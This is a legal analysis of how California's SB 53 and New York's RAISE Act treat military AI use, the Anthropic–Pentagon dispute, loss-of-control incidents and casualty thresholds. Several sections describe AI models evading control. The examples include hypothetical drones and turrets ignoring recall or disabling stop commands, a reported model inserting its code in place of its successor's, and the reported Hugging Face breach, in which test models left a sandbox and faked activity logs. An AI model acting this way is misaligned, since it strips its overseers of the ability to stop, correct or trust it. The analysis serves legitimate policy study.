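Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Air Force lawfully used a frontier model to direct armed drones, the model's developer could leave the danger of those strikes out of its catastrophic-risk assessments, even if a single strike could kill hundreds of people.

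### What the exclusion removes

The exclusion removes a source of risk from the definition but does not exempt any model, contract or company. The RAISE Act does contain exemptions of that kind elsewhere. The New York State Senate's text provides that "nothing in this article shall apply to" accredited universities in the state doing academic research on AI, or to the Empire AI research consortium. Neither state wrote a similar exemption for defense contractors or military models.

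A developer that supplies the Air Force must still publish a frontier AI framework and assess the model it supplies for other dangers, such as a terrorist getting expert help with a nerve agent or a private security firm leaving the model in charge of armed robots. Much of the testing would be the same without the exclusion, because a test of whether a model can fly an armed drone unsupervised gives the same result whoever the customer is. The exclusion only spares the developer from judging how the armed forces are likely to use that ability and how many people might die as a result.

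The exclusion matters more for a model that a company builds only for the armed forces. Such a model would have almost no users outside the federal government, so the developer's assessment could be short, covering mainly theft, misuse by insiders and loss of control. The developer would still have to publish a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, because supplying a model to any third party for use counts as deployment.

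New York's act covers only nongovernmental developers, so the Defense Department would have no duties under it for a model the department trained itself. A private company that trained a model for the department could still be a frontier developer under the act.

### Military use and the dispute with Anthropic

American forces already use frontier models. One of the most detailed public accounts is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by the AI company Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security users. Four months later it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

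The department has used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The military has also confirmed using AI in the Iran conflict, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the department had deployed.

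In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The dispute was at least partly about who should set the limits on Claude's use. According to the district court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24 but said the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it.

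Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the term. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk". One of the statutes the department relied on defines this as a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On August 27, the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but noted that the department could still choose its AI suppliers.

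On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

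On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The litigation concerns procurement law, due process and free speech, not any state's AI law or whether a fully autonomous attack would be lawful.

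### Borderline activities

#### Contractors

The exclusion covers activity "of" the federal government and does not mention contractors. If a company's employees fly drones on missions that military officers order and supervise, they are taking part in the government's activity, and a court would probably apply the exclusion. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). It held that a contractor whose dikes on the Missouri River had washed away a family's land was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the work and the contractor had done what the government asked.

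A contractor's own business is not an activity of the federal government. Suppose a drone maker has a frontier model fly armed prototypes in the hope of winning an Air Force contract. The Air Force has not ordered the flights and may not know about them, so they are the company's activity.

#### State police and the National Guard

State police are not part of the federal government, so the exclusion would not apply if they used a frontier model to run an armed robot, even if a federal grant had paid for the robot.

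The National Guard normally answers to a state's governor. In California it belongs to the state's Military Department, but the president can call its units into federal service, as CalMatters explains. A Guard unit using an armed drone on the governor's orders is therefore outside the exclusion, but the same unit could come within it if the president took command. Guard members can also serve under a governor's command with federal pay. The exclusion probably does not apply to them, because whose activity it is seems to depend more on who gives the orders than on who provides the money.

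#### Conduct that a court later holds unlawful

President Trump called members of the California National Guard into federal service in June 2025 over Governor Newsom's objection. That September, a federal trial judge ruled that their use in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in law enforcement, and the government appealed. If the troops had been using a developer's AI model, the developer could not have known at the start whether the deployment was lawful.

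The definition concerns foreseeable risk, so the developer must consider in advance whether federal users might act unlawfully. A later ruling against the government would not by itself show that the developer's assessment was inadequate, but it could create a duty to report. If a court held two years after a strike that soldiers had unlawfully used an unsupervised model to kill 60 civilians, the developer might then have to treat the deaths as a critical safety incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

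A lawful activity can also end in an accident. If soldiers followed every rule while testing a gun controlled by a model, and the gun fired on spectators, the risk would still come from a lawful federal test. The exclusion would probably apply, unless the model had evaded control, in which case it is less clear that the shooting was the government's activity.

#### Models that are stolen or passed on

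If a foreign intelligence service stole a model built for the Air Force and used it in an attack, the attack would not be federal activity. The developer must consider that risk, and its framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights. If the theft led to even one injury, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. But a developer with no access to the military's networks might not find out about the theft unless the government told it.

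The government might also give a model to an ally. The transfer could be lawful federal activity, but an attack the ally later carried out with the model would be the ally's activity.

#### Tests before delivery

A developer's tests of a model before delivery are its own activity, even if it designed the model for the Pentagon. If its engineers let the model control live weapons on a private range, the developer must assess the danger as a risk from internal use and send the state a summary of that assessment. Tests that the government runs are federal activity. The Defense Department and cloud providers tested each new Claude model before the department approved it for operations, and the district court found that Anthropic did not perform or supervise those tests. Handing over a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it would not trigger a transparency report.

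### Who decides whether a secret operation is lawful

Neither law specifies who decides whether a federal activity is lawful. In practice, the developer judges this first, when it chooses what to assess, and it often knows very little about the operations. A company with an "any lawful use" contract would probably rely on the government's promise to follow the law. If that reliance was reasonable and in good faith, the company would have a defense against a claim that it misled the public about catastrophic risk.

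A state attorney general who disagreed could sue, leaving a judge to decide. However, the attorney general has no right to see classified records, and the federal government could keep them out of court by invoking the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Without the records, a state would struggle to show that an operation was unlawful. Courts often require whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, which would help the state, but they also tend to presume that officials acted properly.

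Even the government's legal reasoning may be secret. In 2010, the Justice Department finished its memorandum on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, but the public first saw it in 2014, after a court ordered its release. A developer that had to judge in 2011 whether that operation was lawful could not have read the government's main legal justification for it.

### Intergovernmental immunity

Under the constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or the companies it deals with. The doctrine goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that Maryland could not punish a postal employee for driving a mail truck without a state license. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), it struck down a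 Washington workers' compensation law that singled out federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site.

California therefore could not order the Air Force to assess its own drones. It has more freedom to regulate the Air Force's suppliers, as long as it treats them like other companies. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld state rules requiring out-of-state companies that sold liquor to military bases to label the bottles and file monthly reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies regardless of their customers, and mostly require assessments and documents. Requiring these companies to assess military uses would probably be constitutional on similar reasoning.

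The federal government could reasonably counter that the laws would let a state enforce limits on military operations. Large developers must follow the safeguards in their published frameworks or face penalties, so if a framework restricted how soldiers could use a model, the state would be enforcing that restriction. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court found that California's ban on private detention centers was probably invalid as applied to immigration detention, because it would have given the state control over a federal operation.

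The exclusion avoids this argument in most cases. Immunity is a defense that a developer might have to establish in court after a state sues it, whereas the exclusion applies from the start. The exclusion also applies wherever the activity takes place, while a separate body of law limits state authority on some military land. The California Attorney General's Office (2024), in an analysis involving Fort Irwin, quotes an 1897 statute in which the state gave the United States exclusive jurisdiction over land it held for military purposes. Because such limits depend on location, they offer little protection to a developer writing a risk assessment in a San Francisco office.

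### Federal contracts and redactions

SB 53 also does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had a clause on conflicts with federal contracts, but its definition of critical harm did not exclude federal activity. Under that bill, a developer selling to the Pentagon would have needed to identify a contract term that it could not honor while obeying state law, whereas SB 53 lets the developer leave lawful federal activity out of its assessments regardless of the contract's terms.

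SB 53's contract clause can still excuse a developer from duties that the exclusion does not affect. If a classified contract prohibited a developer from revealing that a model existed, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on it. An "any lawful use" term is less likely to cause a conflict, because a developer can allow every lawful use and still assess the dangers. But if the developer's framework promised to block all users from designing nerve agents, a contract requiring it to remove that safeguard for a lawful defensive program could conflict with its duty to follow the framework.

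The clause does not require the contract term to have a security purpose. A federal agency and a developer could in principle avoid parts of SB 53 by agreeing to a contract term that conflicts with those parts. New York's act has no such clause, so a developer there would have to write an exception for federal users into its framework or rely on the Constitution.

| Provision | Effect | California | New York |
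|---|---|---|---|
| Federal-activity exclusion | Removes the risk from the definition | Yes | Yes |
| Federal-contract clause | Removes any duty that strictly conflicts with the contract | Yes | No |
| National security redactions | Removes passages from published documents, but not the duty to assess | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on federal preemption | Removes any duty that federal law overrides | Yes | No, but the Constitution has the same effect |

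A developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. California requires officials to "strongly consider" national security risks before passing on incident reports, while New York leaves this to its AI office's discretion.

### What contracts and federal policy have to settle

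For American forces, the limits on using a frontier model to operate a weapon come from federal law, the law of war, Pentagon policy and the supplier's contract. The main policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which, as revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

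An "any lawful use" contract adds very little to these limits, because it permits the uses that the state definitions exclude and forbids only uses that other law already prohibits. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter, but the company had no technical means to enforce it. It also had limited bargaining power. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time of the break, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater".

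The public learned many details of Anthropic's terms because the two sides argued in the press and then in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. State transparency reports would replace only a little of the information that such disputes reveal. They must list "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use, which would include a ban in a company's standard policy but probably not a term in a single military contract.

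### Arguments for and against the exclusion

The main argument for the exclusion is that states should have no role in national defense. The Constitution gives control of the armed forces to Congress and the president, and generally prohibits states from waging war. In the Anthropic case, Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Both were discussing a company's role, but a state arguably has a weaker claim to one, since it doesn't make the product and isn't a party to the contract.

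A public estimate of how an American weapon might fail would be useful to an enemy, and a state emergency agency or financial regulator has little experience judging military operations.

These arguments are more persuasive against state control than against disclosure. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state veto the sale of a model. Developers can already redact published documents to protect national security, and their reports to the states on internal use are confidential. Legislators could have relied on those provisions and kept military uses in the definition.

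In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful federal activity can still be catastrophic. Her example is atomic bomb testing in Nevada, which was lawful but killed people and damaged the health of others. The comparison is imperfect because much of the harm came from fallout over years of tests, and SB 53 requires a single incident. But her point does not depend on it, since one lawful strike or weapons test can also kill more than 50 people.

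Luskin is especially concerned about whistleblowers, because SB 53 repeats the exclusion in its section on retaliation. Suppose an engineer warns that a model the Army plans to use without supervision often mistakes crowds of civilians for troops. An attack based on a reasonable mistake can be lawful, so the "catastrophic risk" ground might not protect the engineer. Yet the danger is much like the one that led Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The engineer would have a stronger case if the known error rate made the planned use unlawful.

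The armed forces are also the American customer most likely to put frontier models in charge of lethal weapons on a large scale. Under the exclusion, developers do not have to tell the public or the states how dangerous that use might be. Developers' assessments of models for other customers may reveal some of the same weaknesses, but probably not the weaknesses of a version trained only for military use. The case for state involvement is strongest for information about such a version's reliability. The developer should be testing reliability anyway and can report the results without describing any military operation.

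## Models that evade control, whatever the weapon

California's loss-of-control clause applies when a frontier model is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). New York's wording is the same. The clause lists no weapons or crimes, so its reach depends on what "evading", "control" and "user" mean, and neither act defines them.

### What counts as evading control

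Evading control ordinarily means escaping it or getting around it, which is more than malfunctioning. Suppose a frontier model flying an armed drone keeps attacking after its operator orders the drone home. The model has evaded control if it received the order and ignored it, or if it had switched off the receiver so that nobody could interrupt the mission, but not if the order never arrived because the radio was broken.

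The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew a similar distinction in its September 2025 analysis. Its example of misaligned behavior was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a harbor and ramming other boats, because this scored more points than finishing the race. People could still stop the program. The committee then described behavior "beyond malfunctions", including a model due for replacement that inserted its own code where its successor was supposed to go. The distinction is not sharp, since the analysis elsewhere lists loss of control as a type of malfunction.

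Misuse differs from evasion because the model does what a person wants. The committee expected developers to explain whether risks arise from "misuse or model evasion", which suggests that it saw the two as separate. The difference matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's safety rules. If a user jailbroke a model and got expert help with a truck bomb, a lawyer could argue that the model had evaded its developer's control. On that reading, the evasion clause would cover much of the help with conventional weapons that the weapons-assistance clause leaves out.

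This argument is weak because the clause requires the model to evade control, and here the user did. It would also have the odd result that a developer prohibiting help with bombs would face a catastrophic risk whenever its safeguards failed, while one allowing such help would not.

Theft of a model's weights also differs from evasion. A spy who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere has taken it out of the developer's control, but the model may be following the spy's instructions perfectly. It would be evading control if it copied its own weights to an outside computer against its developer's wishes.

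The word "or" is slightly ambiguous. "Avoiding the police or the press" usually means avoiding both, so a developer could argue that a model must escape both its developer and its user. The more natural reading is that escaping either is enough, because often only one of them has any control. For example, Anthropic could not shut down the Claude models that the Defense Department had deployed, so only the department could have lost control of them.

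A model that refuses an order is probably not evading control. If it declines to fire because its developer trained it to, the user can still switch it off. The case would be different if the model pretended to obey or prevented the user from handing the weapon to a human.

### Armed models inside and outside the clause

Suppose a security company puts a frontier model in charge of robots armed with rifles at a port. The model blocks its supervisors' stop command and shoots 60 dockworkers. The loss-of-control clause covers the attack, even though the weapons were rifles and a jury might have called the killings manslaughter.

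The clause also covers arson and other crimes that the unsupervised-conduct clause leaves out, if an escaped model does enough damage. It applies even to killings that would be lawful in war if a soldier carried them out. For example, it would cover an attack in which an allied army's model ignored a recall order and destroyed an enemy barracks, killing 60 soldiers.

If the security company's owner ordered the robots to shoot the dockworkers and the model obeyed, the loss-of-control clause would not apply. The unsupervised-conduct clause would cover the attack if the owner gave the order and left. If he instead watched the video and directed the robots throughout, none of the three clauses would apply. A violation of the developer's terms of use would not change this, because the owner, not the model, would have broken them.

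To assess this risk, a developer therefore has to test both how well a model handles weapons and whether it accepts correction and shutdown. A model that reliably accepts correction and shutdown is less likely to escape, but this does not lower the risk from a user who intends to kill, since that user benefits from an obedient model.

### A military system that escapes its operators

Suppose the Air Force lawfully uses a frontier model to fly armed drones, and the model blocks its operators' commands and kills 60 villagers. It is unclear whether the federal-activity exclusion covers the risk of such an attack.

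The developer would emphasize that the deployment was lawful and that nobody would have died without it. The exclusion covers risk "from" lawful activity, and "from" is broad enough to include unintended results, such as an accident during a lawful weapons test.

A state attorney general would answer that the killings themselves were not the government's activity, because the government no longer directed the model. If a soldier deserted with a rifle the Army had lawfully issued and shot 60 civilians, few people would call the shooting an activity of the Army.

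The attorney general's argument seems somewhat stronger. The exclusion exists mainly to keep states out of military decisions, and no official decided on this attack. The danger also comes partly from the model's tendency to escape control, which its developer can test for before delivery. The argument for applying the exclusion is stronger if the model strayed only a little, for example by completing an assigned strike seconds after a recall order. A cautious developer would include the risk of escape in its assessment of a military model.

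### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of catastrophic risk looks ahead. A developer may have to assess the danger that a model will escape with a weapon even if no model has ever done so. The duty to report a critical safety incident mostly applies after someone has been hurt. The four kinds of incident in the New York State Senate's text, which match California's, differ in the harm they require:

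| Incident | Harm required | Must it involve a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | Harm resulting from that risk | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | Yes, the deception must show that the risk has materially increased |

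The federal-activity exclusion does not apply to loss-of-control incidents, because they do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. If an Air Force model escaped its operators' control and injured one mechanic, the developer would have to report the injury once it found out, unless a federal contract strictly conflicted with California's reporting requirement.

A loss-of-control incident under the acts requires death or bodily injury, so property damage alone is not enough. Fortune (2026) describes the duty more broadly, as covering "injuries or damages". If an escaped model blew up an empty warehouse worth $300 million, the developer would not have to report the explosion as a loss of control. Damage of more than $1 billion could count as a materialized catastrophic risk.

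It is less clear whether a catastrophic risk has materialized when an attack of the kind a developer feared kills only 12 people. On the simpler reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties. An attorney general could reply that the acts require only "harm" from the risk and don't repeat the number. This disagreement matters more if a model kills 12 people on its user's orders. It matters little if the model has escaped, because the developer must then report even a single injury as a loss of control.

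Legislators added some of the harm requirements late. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made in response to opponents narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Yet the committee also wrote that reporting should help identify potential harms before they become catastrophes, and gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped make a bioweapon. Under the enacted wording, that discovery would probably not be a critical safety incident until the weapon hurt someone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

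### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test of this wording was the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which involved computer systems rather than weapons. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype. To test the models, the company had reduced their safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment.

The models appear to have evaded their developer's control in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI had tried to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI has not accepted that description. At a hearing on August 10, its representative John Lindsay testified that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said the relevant factors include whether a model is pursuing the objective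 it was given and whether humans could contain it. He declined to classify the incident until OpenAI had finished its investigation.

A model can evade control while pursuing its assigned objective. The OpenAI models were trying to solve the problems they had been given, but they left the place where OpenAI had confined them to do it. A model would likewise be evading control if it disabled a drone's recall system to finish destroying its assigned target.

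Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager there, testified that the models had not broken out of the test environment, which an outside evaluator had mistakenly left connected to the internet. This looks more like a failure of supervision than evasion. In a similar case with a weapon, an engineer would forget to disconnect a gun, and the model would fire live rounds in what its instructions describe as a simulation.

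#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only California's law was in force, and the breach had not caused the harm that three of its four kinds of incident require. The breach could therefore qualify only as the fourth kind, deception of the developer, which Arnold and Llerena analyzed element by element in July.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

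The acts also exclude deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking on a specific task, not to provoke a break-in at a real company. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which does not exclude every incident during a test.

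They thought the hardest element to meet was the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited, so the incident seemed far from one that caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

That conclusion is debatable. The element concerns what an incident shows about future danger, and an incident that does little harm can reveal a large risk. This one showed that models could escape confinement and carry out a cyberattack without human direction, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company's database is far from causing a disaster, and that it had deliberately turned off safeguards that its public models have.

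More evidence of deception came in late August, when the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it harder to argue that the models were merely persistent, but it does not show that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

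#### The state's response

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August 10 hearing that the incident fell short of the reporting threshold, but he did not explain which requirement it did not meet. He spoke before the finding about the faked logs. He said the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosures.

Some of the discussion at the hearing confused the reporting duty with the definition of catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that loss of control under SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, whereas a loss-of-control incident requires only one death or injury. The confusion did not affect the result for loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The hearing's background paper, the California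 Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), is more accurate. It describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but it omits deception.

Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", though the agency's view does not bind a court. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

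### Near misses with weapons

A near miss with a weapon could go unreported for the same reasons. Suppose a developer tests a frontier model on a gun turret at a private range. The model disables the remote stop and fires at an empty hillside for ten minutes before engineers cut the power. If nobody is hurt, the developer has to report the event only if the model also deceived the developer and the deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. The model might have deceived the developer by, for example, sending false readings that showed the stop was working. If a ricochet had cut an engineer's arm, the developer would have to report the loss of control even if the model had not deceived it.

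The deception category is even narrower when a customer has the weapon, because it covers only deception of the model's developer. If a model flying a drone told the drone company's operators that it was returning to base while it circled a town, the developer would not have to report this unless the model had also deceived the developer or someone was hurt.

The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not solve the problem, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If an escaped model were flying armed drones over a city but had not yet hurt anyone, the acts might not require the developer to warn the police. The developer would still have strong reasons to warn them, including the risk of being sued for negligence.

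Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control and model theft should be reportable even when they cause no harm. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A near miss still affects duties concerning future risks. After the turret test, the developer could hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. A large developer would have to consider the test when assessing catastrophic risk, and its framework must already address the danger of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. The state might learn something from the developer's next confidential summary of its assessment of internal risks, but the acts do not require the summary to describe individual events.

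An employee might tell the state sooner. SB 53's loss-of-control clause covers any weapon, so the law's whistleblower section could protect a safety engineer who had good reason to warn the attorney general that the turret model might escape again and kill more than 50 people. This protection could apply even if the company had no duty to report the test.

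## Casualty thresholds, single incidents and causal contribution

A model's conduct can fit one of the three clauses without posing a catastrophic risk, because the likely harm may be too small or the model may contribute too little to it. The worst attacks with conventional weapons exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the alternative of $1 billion in property damage. No publicly known attack has caused harm on that scale with a chatbot's help.

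### Counting deaths, injuries and damage

The threshold for people is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The natural reading adds deaths and serious injuries together, so a bombing that kills 20 people and seriously injures 35 others counts as 55. A developer could instead argue for two separate tests, one for more than 50 deaths and one for more than 50 serious injuries. An attack that killed 50 people and seriously injured another 50 would then not qualify, which would be a strange result in a law about disasters. The wording also supports the combined count, because it applies a single number to people who are killed or seriously injured.

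Published summaries fit the natural reading. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) listed deaths and serious injuries as one item and property damage as another. QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a reposted Vox article, refers to "more than 50 casualties". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis refers to "more than 50 deaths" at one point but includes serious injuries when describing the definition in full.

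Casualties and property damage are counted separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of buildings would meet neither threshold.

Neither act defines "serious injury", and other state laws define similar phrases differently. New York's Insurance Law uses the same term to decide who may sue after a car accident, and its definition includes any fracture. The state's Penal Law has a stricter definition of "serious physical injury", which generally requires a substantial risk of death or some lasting harm. California's Penal Code counts concussions and broken bones as "serious bodily injury".

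The choice matters most for bombings, which often injure far more people than they kill. The bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260, of whom 17 lost limbs. A similar attack could well exceed the threshold if every fracture and concussion counts, but might stay below it if only lasting harm does.

An attorney general might also argue that psychological trauma is a serious injury because the definition, unlike other parts of the acts, does not use the word "physical" or "bodily". Almost any attack on a large crowd would then qualify. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this reading, because the definition puts serious injury next to death.

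The property threshold covers "tangible or intangible property", whoever owns it. Neither act specifies whether to measure a loss by market value or replacement cost. Lost revenue is not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property". In December 2018, for example, reports of drones near Gatwick Airport in England disrupted about 1,000 flights, and airlines lost money although nothing was damaged. The committee's analysis in one place describes the test as damage to "rights in money or property", which would favor counting the airlines' losses, but the enacted text does not contain those words.

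Neither state counts a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage (section 1423 of New York's act; section 22757.16 in California, with a matching provision for whistleblowers). If drones did $300 million of damage to a refinery and its owner's market value fell by $4 billion, only the $300 million would count. According to the committee, this exclusion was one of the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

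The $1 billion property threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so it becomes easier to meet as prices rise. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing is commonly estimated to have caused $652 million in damage, which is about $1.4 billion at today's prices. The same destruction would meet the threshold now.

### A forecast with no stated probability

A developer must apply these thresholds to attacks that have not happened, by deciding whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on that scale. The acts set no minimum probability for that risk and no period over which to measure it.

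In negligence law, harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, even without predicting exactly how it would happen. "Material" presumably excludes remote or trivial risks. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case over what a company had to tell investors about a possible merger, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

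If a state court borrowed that approach, a small chance of a very large disaster could be material. Suppose one developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will escape control and kill 2,000 people, an average of two deaths a year. Another estimates a 1 in 20 chance each year of an escape that kills 60, an average of three. Both risks look material, although the second is 50 times as likely. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 60 people probably would not be material. Two careful companies could disagree about whether a risk between these extremes is material. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect both from a claim that they had misled the public.

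A developer can now hardly call the use of chatbots to plan attacks unforeseeable. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's investigative office, found that common chatbots produced viable attack plans in covert tests. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that one of the plans was for a mass-casualty bombing. However, help with an ordinary bomb is outside the weapons-assistance clause, so the finding does not by itself create a duty to assess that kind of help.

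A developer that thinks an unsupervised model could shoot into a crowded nightclub cannot sensibly predict whether there would be 49 victims or 51. In a forecast, the threshold of 50 therefore mainly excludes kinds of attack that rarely reach that scale, such as stabbings. The exact count matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether a catastrophic risk has materialized and whether it must file a report.

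### Past attacks measured against the thresholds

The table compares eight attacks with the numerical thresholds alone. No frontier model is known to have played a part in any of them, and a similar attack that met a threshold would fall within the definition only if one of the three clauses also applied. The figures, which exclude attackers who died, come from the FBI for Oklahoma City, from Indian and French authorities for Mumbai, Paris and Nice, from local authorities for Orlando and Las Vegas, and from a Royal Commission for Christchurch.

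| Attack | Main weapon | Killed | Injured | Does it meet a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | Several hundred | Yes, on deaths alone |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Guns, grenades and bombs | 166 | About 300 | Yes, on deaths alone; so does the main railway station by itself |
| Paris, 2015 | Guns and suicide bombs | 130 | More than 350 | Yes, on deaths alone; so does the Bataclan concert hall by itself |
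| Pulse nightclub, Orlando, 2016 | Guns | 49 | 53 | Only if serious injuries count |
| Nice, 2016 | Truck driven into a crowd | 86 | More than 400 | Yes, on deaths alone |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Guns | 60 | More than 400 by gunfire or shrapnel | Yes, on deaths alone |
| Christchurch, 2019 | Guns | 51 | 40 by gunfire | On deaths alone, only if the two mosques are one incident |
| Russian air bases, June 2025 | Explosive drones | None confirmed | None confirmed | Only on property damage |

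The Pulse shooting is the clearest example of why it matters whether deaths and serious injuries are added together. The gunman killed 49 people and wounded 53, so if they are added, two serious injuries are enough to reach 51. If deaths and injuries were separate tests, at least 51 of the 53 wounded would need to have serious injuries, because the death toll would reach only 50 even if it included the gunman, whom police killed. The word "people" has no exception for attackers, although a court might doubt that legislators had them in mind.

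The death toll from the Christchurch attack stayed at exactly 50 for almost seven weeks, until another victim died in a hospital. The acts set no deadline for deaths, so a late death should count, and it could make an attack reportable weeks after it happened.

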